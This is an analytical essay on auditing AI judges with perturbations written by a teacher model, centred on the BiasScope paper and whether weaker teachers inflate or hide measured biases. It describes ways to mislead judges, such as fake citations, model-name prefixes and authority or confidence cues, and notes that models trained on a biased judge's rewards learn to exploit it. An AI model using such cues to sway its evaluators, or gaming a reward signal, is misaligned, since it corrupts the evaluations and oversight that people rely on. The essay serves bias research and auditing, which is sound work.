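# Do weaker teacher models add spurious biases when they write the perturbations for audits of AI judges?

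## How an audit of an AI judge with generated perturbations works

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates text written by other language models. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), judges now rank models, supply the reward signal during training, and pick the best of several candidate answers when a model is in use. A systematic error in a judge therefore affects all three uses. For example, if a judge overrates confident prose, a model trained on its rewards will learn to write confidently, whether or not it has grounds to.

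Some judges are ordinary chat models prompted with instructions, and others have had extra training for the task. The word "judge" also covers reward models, which do closely related work and score an answer directly as a number.

An AI judge can score one answer (scored judging) or pick the better of two answers to the same question (pairwise judging). In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) prefer pairwise judging for most tests because, they argue, a score given without a reference answer shifts easily with the context. However, many judges favour whichever answer is in a certain position. To account for this, Tan and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as mistakes.

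### What counts as a bias

A judge that gives more weight to detail than other judges do is not necessarily biased, because an open-ended question may have no right weighting of qualities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 judges over 50,013 answer pairs and asked them about individual qualities, such as clarity or level of detail, as well as the overall winner. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed in 85.9% of the comparisons analysed on which answer had more of a given quality. Much of their disagreement seems to come from how heavily they weight each quality.

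To speak of bias one needs a feature that ought to carry no weight at all. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a definition for scored judging. Let *x* be a question together with an answer, let *s* be the judge's score, and let *T* be any change to the answer that preserves its factual content and its logical structure. An unbiased judge then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)],$$

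so that the change makes no difference to the score on average, and any significant departure from equality counts as bias. The changes they tried include putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, adding a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful, and inserting an academic-looking citation.

The definition also explains why audits change answers instead of just collecting verdicts. If a judge usually picks the longer answer, that is only weak evidence of bias, because longer answers are often more complete and the judge may be responding to the completeness. So the auditor takes an answer, changes only the suspected feature, called the target cue, and asks the judge again. The changed answer is called a perturbation. If the two versions differ only in the cue, then only the cue can explain a different verdict.

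The argument depends on that condition, and whether the condition holds depends on the writer of the perturbations. A fixed rule can add a label to an answer without changing any of its words. Making a page of reasoning sound more confident means rewriting it, which no simple rule can do, so auditors usually give this kind of change to a second language model, the audit's generator.

Ye and colleagues built CALM, an early method of this type that tests for a fixed list of 12 biases. A language model modifies an answer or the judge's instructions, and CALM compares the judge's verdicts before and after the change. CALM also gives the judge the unmodified question twice to measure how often its verdict changes anyway.

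One of their illustrations concerns two answers about which of two decimals is larger. The target cue is false authority:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.8 > 3.11 | 3.8 > 3.11 |
| Wrong answer | 3.11 > 3.8 | 3.11 > 3.8 (Patel, R. (2018), *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics*, p. 143) |

The citation is invented and leaves the wrong answer just as wrong. A judge that chose the right answer before the change and the wrong one after it has given weight to a fake book. The pairwise version of the test has an advantage over Xu and colleagues' scored version because one answer is known to be false, so switching to it is a mistake however one defines a good answer.

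### How BiasScope searches for biases

An audit that uses a fixed list of biases can find only the biases on that list. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, aims to automate the search for others. Its generator is a language model, called the teacher model, that does much more than write perturbations.

The method needs one set of answer pairs for finding candidate biases and another for testing them. To find biases, Lai and colleagues use the dataset of *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Nearly half are reasoning problems and a quarter are about safety. To test the biases, they use JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is factually wrong. Tan and colleagues made these pairs by asking a strong model the same hard question several times, keeping the questions it sometimes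 got right and sometimes got wrong, and pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Since the same model wrote both answers, style gives the judge little help. In one pair, the question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The correct answer is 0.5 bits. The other answer uses the same kind of formula but mistakes the channel's output power for the signal power and gets 0.7925. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, 350 written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding.

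The search starts from a library of seven known biases. A judge may favour:

- longer (or shorter) answers;
- information in a particular position;
- appeals to authority;
- answers that carry the name of a well-known model;
- correct conclusions, whatever fallacies led to them;
- a positive or negative tone;
- text that comes with a claim to have been revised.

For each RewardBench pair, the procedure picks one bias at random and gives the teacher the question, the rejected answer and the bias's definition. The teacher has to rewrite the answer so that its tone, emphasis or reasoning reflects the bias. It must keep the final answer word for word and should keep the length about the same, unless the bias is about length.

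The definitions in the library describe tendencies of judges, so the teacher has to work out for itself what a text that exploits each tendency would look like. This is easy enough for authority but less obvious for overlooked fallacies. The prompt also allows minor adjustments that improve clarity and persuasiveness, even though the test is supposed to change only one thing.

The judge under audit then compares the untouched better answer with the rewritten worse one, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The procedure keeps the pairs that the judge got wrong, along with the reasoning, and asks the judge to explain each choice again, starting from that reasoning. Lai and colleagues call this error cascading, and they expect a model that elaborates on a mistake to reveal more of what caused it. The extra step modestly increased the number of biases they found, from 25 to 27 in one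 judge and from 43 to 48 in another. The pairs kept include any that the judge would have got wrong even without the rewriting.

Next, the teacher receives the question, both answers, the judge's choice and the judge's explanations, and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias. It then compares each new bias with the ones in the library and drops the new bias if it is the same as, or very similar to, an existing one.

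Some of the results are plausible general tendencies, such as a preference for formal language or novel ideas. Others look more like single mistakes labeled as biases. For example, the list for the smallest judge includes an "algorithm misidentification bias", a name the teacher came up with when the judge mistook two pieces of code for the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers.

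Every candidate that survives the merging goes on to the test. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in all 620 JudgeBench pairs so that they carry the candidate bias, and the judge evaluates the pairs both with and without the rewriting. The measure is the error rate:

$$\mathrm{Err}(D) = \frac{W(D)}{N(D)}$$

Here $N(D)$ is the number of pairs in the dataset *D*, and $W(D)$ is the number of those pairs in which the judge picks the wrong answer. Write $\tilde{D}_j$ for the pairs rewritten to carry candidate bias $b_j$. The candidate becomes a validated bias if

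$$\mathrm{Err}(\tilde{D}_j) > \mathrm{Err}(D).$$

Validated biases join the library, and the whole cycle runs again with the larger library, for at most four rounds.

The rule requires no minimum difference or test of statistical significance, so one additional mistake in 620 pairs is enough to pass. Rewriting almost any text will flip a few verdicts in each direction, so a candidate with no real effect on the judge would probably pass nearly half the time.

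The teacher rewrites answers (once to provoke mistakes and again to test the candidate biases), names the biases, and merges duplicates. Swapping the teacher changes all three steps at once. A weaker teacher may end up with fewer validated biases because it wrote less effective perturbations, diagnosed the judge's mistakes badly, or merged distinct biases. We cannot tell from the final count which of these happened. This complicates the one comparison of teachers that Lai and colleagues made, from which they conclude that the rises in error mainly reflect genuine biases of the judges.

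### The main run

In their main experiment, Lai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher and audited seven open models. They chose open models because the full procedure is expensive to run on commercial ones. For each judge, they averaged the error on perturbed pairs over all of that judge's validated biases.

| Judge | Validated biases | Error on original pairs (%) | Error on perturbed pairs (%) | Rise (points) |
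|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6 | 53.1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3 | 50.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9 | 51.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4 | 48.1 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7 | 47.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9 | 42.7 | 5.8 |

The error rate rose for every judge, by 6.9 points on average. Random guessing would produce an error rate of 50%, so several of these judges had little accuracy to lose. This probably explains part of the pattern across subjects. Mathematics, where all seven judges started with their lowest error rates, had the largest average rise, at 11.1 points. In two cases where a judge was already close to guessing, the error rate fell slightly.

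The number of validated biases falls from 48 to 27 to 19 as the Qwen2.5 judges get larger, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that stronger judges are more stable. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the 14-billion-parameter judge has the fewest biases but by far the largest rise in the last column. A weak judge makes more mistakes, which gives the teacher more material in which to find candidate biases, so the count may partly measure how often the judge was wrong to begin with.

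Lai and colleagues' bias-by-bias results for Qwen3-8B show that a "validated" bias can have a large effect or almost none. Four of the judge's 14 biases raised its error rate by nine points or more. With 620 pairs, an error rate near 40% has a standard error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain those four increases. The weakest bias was "moral licensing", the supposed tendency to excuse harmful content that comes with ethical caveats. It raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate was also 37.1% when the judge went through the unmodified pairs again in the third round, so the bias would have failed the test against that baseline. The small effect is not surprising, because the teacher derived the bias from a request for fake news and then had to work it into wrong answers to exam questions and programming problems.

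Some of the 14 biases also overlap. "Educational value bias" and "educational bias" both remained after the merging, and both are preferences for detailed explanations. The count includes length bias, which was one of the original seven.

The average of 6.9 points also calls for caution because it includes only the biases that passed. Candidates that left the error rate unchanged or lowered it were dropped before averaging, so the average was bound to be positive. It measures how much the successful perturbations raised the error rate, and we can infer little from it about the effect of a typical one.

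It is less clear whether the effect carries over to better judges. The seven in the table have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, while the judges that Cao and colleagues studied in September 2026 have up to 2.8 trillion. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in their smallest judge to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7% on this benchmark, and that of Doubao-Seed-1.6, the most robust of the five models tested, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. However, the benchmark contains only rewritten answers that had already misled another model, Qwen3-32B, in both orders. The results therefore show that a text that misleads one judge will often mislead another, but not how often an unselected perturbation would mislead a strong judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a separate benchmark of 12 biases, found that even a strong judge, Claude 3.7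 Sonnet, was highly susceptible to several of them.

Even the solid part of the BiasScope result, the error-rate rises of nine or ten points, comes from comparing wrong answers written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet with versions rewritten by Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen rewrote every answer with the target cue in mind and was allowed to make the answers clearer and more persuasive. Lai and colleagues checked whether longer answers or accidentally corrected ones could explain the increase, and concluded that they could not. But a rewrite can differ from its original in many other ways, and the error rate reflects all of them together, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the judge and how much to the teacher.

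## How a generator's faults get into the measured bias

Lai and colleagues argue that if a teacher introduces its own systematic bias, a less capable teacher "would be more likely to inject additional 'spurious ...". The concern is that a weak model rewrites clumsily and changes more than the target cue, so the audit counts the judge's reaction to the extra changes as a bias of the judge.

The argument that weaker models add spurious biases assumes that their extra changes make the judge pick the wrong answer more often. Some do, but others make the wrong answer easier to reject, which hides biases instead of creating them. The argument also assumes that weaker models make more of the changes that matter. Stronger models probably make some of these changes more often, such as correcting a mistake that the audit needs to keep.

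### What a rewrite changes

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models by having GPT-4o rewrite the answers that those models score. It sorts an answer's features into three groups: the target attribute *W*, features *Z* that rewriting never affects, and features *ξ* that it may affect by accident.

Suppose a generator has to make the wrong answer of 0.7925 bits for channel capacity sound more confident. The target cue is tone. The question and language stay the same, and the final number should too. But the generator may also shorten the answer, turn a paragraph into a list, or reword the step that confuses output power with signal power. Any of these changes could affect how easily a judge spots the mistake.

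How much falls into the group *ξ* depends on the generator. A fixed rule that only appends a citation puts nothing there, while a language model that rewrites the whole answer could put almost everything there.

In a set of film reviews, Reber and colleagues added typos to the ones that start with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos. The reward for one review, with typos in about 30% of its words, rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that review again so that it started with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. The first letter made no difference, and the two points came from the corrected spelling. Anyone who compared only the original with the first rewrite would have concluded that the reward model gives lower rewards to reviews because they start with a vowel.

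### The measured effect as a sum

In an audit like BiasScope, the generator rewrites the wrong answer of each pair, and the result is the rise in the judge's error rate. Call this rise Δ. To a first approximation, it is a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta = c\,s + k + m + r + \varepsilon$$

- **The cue, $c\,s$.** The judge's sensitivity *s* is the number of points by which its error rate would rise if every wrong answer carried the target cue in full and nothing else had changed. This is what the auditor wants to know. The cue strength *c* is 0 if the generator left the cue out and 1 if it put the cue in fully. It can exceed 1 if the generator overdoes it.
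- **Common collateral changes, *k*.** These are the effects of habits that show up in all of the generator's rewrites, whatever the cue. GPT-4o's correction of typos is an example.
- **Collateral changes specific to one instruction, *m*.** A request for a more authoritative answer may also produce a longer one, for instance, while a request for a cheerful answer does not.
- **Answer drift, *r*.** If the generator turns the wrong answer into a right one, the label no longer fits, and a judge that picks the rewritten answer has made no mistake. The definition of bias that Xu and colleagues use covers only changes that preserve the facts and the logic, so these verdicts are not evidence of bias at all.
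- **Chance, *ε*.** Some verdicts would have changed anyway. Chance averages out over all candidate biases, but not over the validated ones.

The term *m* is easy to overlook because the side effects of an instruction are often hard to guess. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) lists some examples. When Llama 3 8B edited texts to make them "humorous", the edited text came out more "melodramatic" than a control text in all 100 comparisons. It also came out more "harassing" in 78 comparisons, against 1 for the control, with 21 abstentions. Edits for "enthusiastic" text came out more "heavy-handed" in 84 comparisons, against 15 for the control. The list contains only failures, so it gives little evidence of how common such side effects are. But if an auditor used this generator to test whether a judge favours humour, the result would partly reflect how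 the judge scores melodrama.

All five terms depend on the judge as well as on the generator. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, gave four judges the same responses with and without typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation. The judges had to decide which of two people, if either, a response supported. With all three kinds of noise at an intensity the paper treats as realistic, Llama-3.1-8B changed 12.3% of its verdicts, Qwen3-8B 6.3%, GPT-5.4 2.1% and Gemma-4-12B 1.8%. BiasScope audited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, among other judges. The same clumsy rewrite could therefore distort an audit of Llama-3.1-8B a lot and hardly affect an audit of GPT-5.4. The changed verdicts also did not cancel out, because noise made judges take a side where they had seen none far more often than it made them drop a side they had taken.

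The auditor sees only one number, Δ, and cannot work out five unknown terms from it. A large rise may come from a sensitive judge, a generator that polishes everything, or both. Extra measurements can narrow this down. For example, a neutral rewrite gives an estimate of *k*.

### When the terms do not add up

The sum leaves out interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. For example, a fake citation may impress a judge in a fluent answer but look absurd in a garbled one. The citation and the fluency then have no separate effects that the auditor could add together.

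Reber and colleagues have to rule this out for their method. They assume that the reward splits into two parts, one that depends on the target attribute and the fixed features, and one that depends on the features a rewrite may alter:

$$\text{reward} = f(X, W, Z) + g(X, \xi)$$

Here *X* is the prompt, and *f* and *g* are the two parts of the reward. The assumption may be reasonable for a reward model, which gives a continuous score, but it is harder to defend for a judge that only names a winner. Suppose polish and the target cue each reduce a judge's margin in favour of the right answer by 1. If the margin is 1.5, neither change flips the verdict alone, but the two together do. If the margin is 0.5, either change is enough, so together they cause one mistake, whereas adding their separate effects would give two.

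Cue strength causes a similar problem. Multiplying *c* by *s* assumes that a cue at half strength has half the effect, but a faint hint of authority might have none. Very strong cues may also have the opposite effect if the judge detects them as manipulation. The sum is most reliable when all the effects are small and few pairs are subject to more than one. Otherwise, it is still useful for working out which way a fault pushes the result.

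### Which way each fault pushes

Whether a generator's faults raise or lower the measured bias depends on which answer it rewrites. In BiasScope, the generator rewrites the incorrect answer, so anything that makes that answer more attractive to the judge raises the error rate.

| Fault | What happens to the wrong answer | Effect on the measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | It becomes clearer, tidier or more fluent | Raises it |
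| Damage | It loses content or becomes garbled | Usually lowers it |
| Weak cue | It carries less of the cue than intended | Lowers it, if the judge has the bias |
| Repair | It becomes correct | Raises it |

If the generator rewrote the right answer instead, polish would lower the error rate and damage would raise it.

The effect of polish is the least certain in size, because judges do not always reward it. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a language model polished human-written scientific papers paragraph by paragraph, while keeping the reported results. The average score from AI reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when 40% of the text had been polished. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no shift towards higher scores when an AI judge rated the relevance of rewritten documents to a search query.

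The difference between the tasks may explain this. Rewriting a document does not change what it is about, so it should not affect a judgment of relevance, whereas a review of a paper also depends on how well the paper reads. A judge on JudgeBench should consider only which answer is correct, but one that cannot solve the problem has little to go on except how convincing each answer looks, and several of the judges in BiasScope were close to guessing.

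A clumsy rewrite can occasionally help the wrong answer. If it drops the line where the channel-capacity answer confuses the two kinds of power, the judge sees only a formula and a number, so the mistake is harder to find. This is one way a weak teacher could create a spurious bias, as Lai and colleagues feared.

Repairs inflate the measured rise in errors more for better judges. After a repair, both answers in the pair are right, but the label still marks the rewritten one as wrong. A judge with no preference between them picks the rewritten answer half the time, so its error rate on repaired pairs is 50%. That is a rise of 10 points for a judge that normally errs in 40% of cases and 40 points for one that normally errs in 10%. The same number of repairs therefore adds four times as much to the better judge's measured rise.

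For the weaker judge, repairing 2% of the answers would add only 0.2 points, or 1.2 points if the judge always chose the repaired answer. Lai and colleagues reported answer drift below 2% in their check, so repair probably explains little of the rise in their main run. Repair could matter more in an audit of a strong judge.

A generator that detects a mistake may also flag it. *Judge Decoding* (2025) forced Llama-405B to start with a wrong reply and let it continue. The model tried to correct the reply, and when it was too late to do so, it often added that the reply was wrong. In one example, it wrote after a faulty function for doubling the numbers in a list that the code would lead to "wrong outputs". A remark like this in a perturbed answer would help the judge reject the answer, which would lower the judge's error rate.

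### Which faults grow as capability falls

There is good evidence that weaker models do more damage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models had to edit a document and then undo the edit. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them again. A model that restored the original document perfectly would score 100. After one round trip, GPT-5 Nano scored 30.3, GPT-4o 45.6, GPT-5.4 94.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.8. GPT-OSS-120B, which served as a BiasScope teacher, scored 73.1.

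These figures overstate the damage we should expect in an audit. The documents were thousands of words long, much longer than an answer to an exam question. The edits were difficult, and the models also had to ignore many irrelevant files. The damage also depends on the type of text, since most of the models could edit Python files many times without loss. Still, the models would probably rank in roughly the same order in an audit.

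Less capable teachers should also write weak cues more often, although the evidence for this is less direct. They are presumably worse at working out what text would exploit a judge's tendency, especially a subtle one.

A generator can also produce a weak cue because it is careful. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, for example by lowering a patient's blood pressure until they would call the risk low. Frontier models nearly always found an edit that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When asked separately for the smallest edit that would work, the models tended to change too little, and the prediction stayed the same. If the same holds for rewriting answers, telling a generator to leave everything else alone will reduce collateral changes but may also weaken the cue.

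More capable models do not always add less polish. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python programs and asked models to fix them. Because they knew the smallest possible fix, they could measure how much each model changed beyond it. One program needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them checks that nobody had asked for. They also tested several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a close relative of BiasScope's main teacher. The excess fraction of code changed was 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

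The differences between strong models were larger than that. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, made more than four times as many excess changes as Claude Opus 4.7. Over-editing therefore seems to depend more on the particular model than on its capability. The prompt also matters, since asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. BiasScope's prompt, by contrast, allows small improvements in clarity and persuasiveness. However, fixing code is a different task from rewriting prose, and none of these results measure how much the extra changes would affect a judge's decisions.

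Small models also polish text, at least its spelling. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), two 4-billion-parameter models transcribed images of documents that contained deliberate errors. Explicitly telling the models not to correct anything reduced the damage these errors did to the transcription by roughly 30–50%.

Stronger models, by contrast, are clearly better able to repair a wrong answer, because a model cannot reliably correct an answer to a problem it cannot solve. It is less certain whether they do so when told not to. The closest evidence comes from research that uses language models to imitate weak students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested 21 models and found that telling them to act like less proficient students did little to suppress their ability to solve problems. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is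 hard to avoid because a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where the simulated student shows knowledge it should not have.

A teacher in an audit has an easier job than a simulated student, because the mistake is already in the text and the teacher only has to leave it there. Repair should therefore be rarer in audits than these studies might suggest, but when it happens, it will mostly be a fault of strong teachers.

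So the theory allows different predictions about weak teachers. If their clumsiness tends to hide the mistakes in wrong answers, they will produce more spurious biases, as Lai and colleagues expected. If it mostly makes wrong answers look worse, weak teachers will understate the judge's real biases, and their weak cues will add to the understatement. Strong teachers could be the main source of spurious biases if they polish and repair a lot. The outcome depends on the size of each effect, which may differ between judges, cues and prompts.

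### An example with two teachers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge has a real bias that raises its error rate by 6 points when the cue is at full strength. A strong and a weak teacher each write perturbations to test for it. For simplicity, the example ignores chance and assumes that any polish or damage a teacher introduces appears in all of its rewrites.

| Contribution to the measured rise (points) | Strong teacher | Weak teacher |
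|---|---|---|
| Cue strength × true effect | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 |
| Polish | +3 | +1 |
| Damage | 0 | −2 |
| Repair | +2 | +0.5 |
| **Measured rise** | **10.4** | **3.1** |

The weak teacher gives the more accurate estimate, understating the true effect by 2.9 points while the strong teacher overstates it by 4.4. The bias measured with the strong teacher is more than three times as large, so an auditor who picks the teacher that produces the largest rise would pick the less accurate one.

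The weak teacher is accurate because it adds less polish and fewer repairs, even though its perturbations contain little of the cue and some are garbled. With the faults in the table, it comes closer to the truth than the strong teacher for any true effect below 9 points. Above that, the strong teacher comes closer, because the error from the weak cue grows with the size of the effect. If we reduced the strong teacher's polish and repair to half a point each, it would measure 6.4, which is almost exactly right.

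The consequences are worse when the judge does not have the bias at all. The first row of the table is then zero, but the measured error rate still rises by 5 points with the strong teacher and falls by 0.5 with the weak one. BiasScope accepts any candidate that raises the error rate, so, leaving chance aside, it would validate the nonexistent bias with the strong teacher and reject it with the weak one.

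Now suppose chance adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The strong teacher would then validate more than 99% of the candidates that have no effect, and the weak teacher about 37%. The strong teacher would have a longer list of biases, but much of it could be spurious.

With a weak judge, the teacher would have to repair many wrong answers to produce the assumed 2 points. If the judge has a 40% error rate and no preference between two right answers, the teacher would have to repair a fifth of the wrong answers. With a 10% error rate, one in twenty would be enough.

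### Why the audit cannot credit one feature

Researchers who study how texts affect people have long had the same problem. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that they can usually randomise only whole texts, even though they are interested in features within them. For example, researchers might show each voter one of several candidate biographies at random to find out whether voters prefer candidates with military service. The voters' reactions reveal the effect of each biography, but the biographies may also differ in the candidate's occupation or family life. Wibisono and Wang (2026) make a related point about course descriptions in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*. Even if we knew exactly how many more students one paragraph would attract than another, we would not know which of its features to copy into the description of a different course.

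An audit with perturbations avoids part of this problem because it compares two versions of the same answer, but the versions still differ by every change the generator made when it inserted the cue. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes changing one feature of a text while the others stay fixed from assigning the text a label, which may change other features too. The instruction to the generator is like the label, so the measured rise is the effect of giving the instruction rather than the effect of the feature, which the auditor wants to measure.

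Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain why randomisation alone does not help. Standard causal inference assumes that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. In their example, users of an online forum can choose a female icon. If red and blue versions of the icon affect a post's likes differently, and nobody recorded the colour, "the effect of the female icon" is not well defined. Similarly, "a more confident tone" as written by Qwen2.5-72B and as written by GPT-OSS-20B are two versions of one treatment, and a judge may react to them differently even if both contain the same amount of confidence.

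Sometimes it is unclear which changes count as collateral. Suppose the original answer says "I am not sure this step is valid", and the generator deletes the sentence to make the answer sound confident. The deletion could count as a change in tone or as the removal of a correct warning about a mistake. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, deal with this by dividing a text into parts that depend only on the feature of interest, parts that depend only on other properties, and parts that depend on both. They then estimate the effect of the feature with the shared parts held constant. Under this definition, deleting the warning would probably not count towards the effect of a confident tone. An auditor could reasonably choose a broader definition, but has to decide before measuring cue strength, because the same change can be part of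 the cue under one definition and collateral under the other.

Other researchers try to reduce the bundled changes or correct for them. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) intervenes on a language model's internal representation of a feature so that the resulting texts differ mainly in that feature. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead models the rest of the text and estimates how much the result could change if that model missed something important. An auditor could similarly record each perturbation's length, formatting and grammar and adjust for them, but this would not cover anything left unrecorded, such as whether the rewrite made a faulty step harder to notice.

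The auditor also can't solve the problem just by forbidding particular side effects. Feder and colleagues warn that a person or program told to rewrite examples without negation may introduce some other telltale pattern. A teacher that may not lengthen an answer might instead make it more persuasive by cutting the hesitant parts. Another teacher with the same instruction might cut something else, so a difference between their error rates could come from what they cut rather than from the cue.

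## What the published comparison of a weaker and a stronger teacher shows

A weak teacher could either inflate or understate a judge's biases, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger. Lai and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger teacher directly in a short side experiment in the BiasScope paper. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, a critical reply or another comparison of teachers.

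The two teachers were GPT-OSS-120B and the less capable GPT-OSS-20B, open-weight models that OpenAI released together in August 2025. Each ran the BiasScope search on two judges, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Judge | Teacher | Validated biases | Error on original pairs (%) | Error on perturbed pairs (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 12.1 |
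| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 41.7 | 47.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 43.4 | 56.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 7.2 |

The search validated fewer biases with the smaller teacher than with the larger one, and the error rate rose about half as much. The average rise was 12.6 points with the larger teacher. Lai and colleagues report an average rise of 6.3 points with the smaller one, although the overall error rates in their table give 6.6.

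### The argument from the shorter list

Lai and colleagues reason that if weaker teachers added more spurious biases, the smaller teacher's list would be longer, but it was shorter for both judges. They also note that even the weaker teacher's perturbations raised the error rate, so the effect does not seem to require an especially capable teacher. They conclude that the differences they observed "primarily reflect genuine biases". On their conference poster, they go a little further and write that "Stronger teachers reveal more real biases".

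This is a reasonable test of one worry. A teacher so clumsy that almost anything it wrote misled the judge would have produced a long list, and GPT-OSS-20B did not. But the length of the list depends on two things at once. Write *R* for the number of the judge's real biases on the list and *S* for the number of spurious ones. The number of validated biases is then

$$N = R + S.$$

The experiment measured the total number of biases reported (*N*), but the conclusion is about the number of spurious ones (*S*). For example, the larger teacher's 19 biases for Qwen2.5-7B could have been 17 real and 2 spurious, and the smaller teacher's 17 could have been 10 real and 7 spurious. The list would then be shorter even though the number of spurious biases had more than tripled.

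A weaker teacher could well lower *R*, because weak cues, damaged answers and poor diagnoses of the judge's mistakes would all keep real biases off the list.

Weak perturbations also give the teacher fewer of the judge's mistakes to examine, and another experiment in the paper suggests how much the amount of material matters. Lai and colleagues ran a single round of the search on different shares of RM-Bench, a dataset of about 9,000 answer pairs. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the judge, the search found 11 biases using a quarter of the dataset and 21 using all of it. This difference came from the amount of data alone, and it is about as large as the gap between the two GPT-OSS teachers for the same judge.

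An early difference can also grow, because each round builds on the biases validated so far and the search ends when a round adds none. Lai and colleagues found that judges that started with more biases also ended with more. A few candidates passing or failing by chance in the first round could therefore account for part of the gap between 19 and 9.

The paper gives the number of biases that passed for each teacher but not the number proposed, which would help interpret the results. If GPT-OSS-20B proposed 10 biases for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 9 passed, its perturbations worked but it proposed few candidates. If it proposed 60 and 9 passed, most of its perturbations or diagnoses failed.

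Knowing how much the two lists overlap would be just as useful. If the larger teacher's 19 biases included all nine of the smaller teacher's, this would support the view that the larger teacher detects more of the biases that exist. If the lists had little in common, at least one of them would depend heavily on the teacher used to produce it.

### How a bias with no effect can pass

The number of candidates also matters because BiasScope's test has no minimum rise, so candidates with no effect can pass by luck. For such a candidate, let *b* be the number of verdicts that the rewriting changes from right to wrong, and *c* the number that it changes from wrong to right. The candidate passes if *b* is greater than *c*. Without a real effect, a change in one direction is as likely as a change in the other, so

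$$P(b > c) = \frac{1 - P(b = c)}{2}.$$

If 90 verdicts change, the probability of a tie is about 8%, and the candidate passes 46% of the time. A teacher that proposed 20 useless biases would therefore add about nine to the list by chance. Ninety changes would be 15% of the pairs, slightly more than the 12.3% of verdicts that typos and similar noise changed for Llama-3.1-8B in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues.

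The chance of passing may be even higher. If rewriting makes a judge's verdicts more random on pairs it used to get right, its error rate moves towards 50%. Suppose a judge errs in 40% of cases, and rewriting turns a random tenth of its verdicts into 50/50 guesses. The error rate then rises by one point on average, and the candidate passes about 85% of the time. The error rate would not rise this way if the verdicts that changed were already guesses.

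A candidate bias can also get more than one try, because the published procedure keeps no record of rejected biases. The teacher may propose a similar bias in a later round, under a new name and with newly written perturbations. With a 46% chance of passing on each try, a candidate has a 71% chance of passing at least once in two independent tries.

The detailed results for Qwen3-8B, one of the judges in the main run, give an idea of how many biases pass by luck. Besides "moral licensing", only "stereotype bias" came close to failing, with a difference of five pairs. The judge's error rate on the unmodified pairs changed by up to half a point between rounds, even though Lai and colleagues fixed the random seeds and made the models always choose the most likely next token.

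The other 12 biases of Qwen3-8B each raised its error rate by at least 3.8 points. With 90 changed verdicts, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points by chance alone, so all 12 would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires a rise of about 2.5 points. A stricter test would be appropriate if the teacher had tried many candidates, but most of the biases on this list don't appear to be due to chance.

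The same is probably true of GPT-OSS-20B's lists, because its average rises of 6.0 and 7.2 points are slightly larger than the 5.8 points for Qwen3-8B. The weak rule is still a problem for the comparison of counts, because two candidates passing by chance would be enough to explain the difference between 19 and 17.

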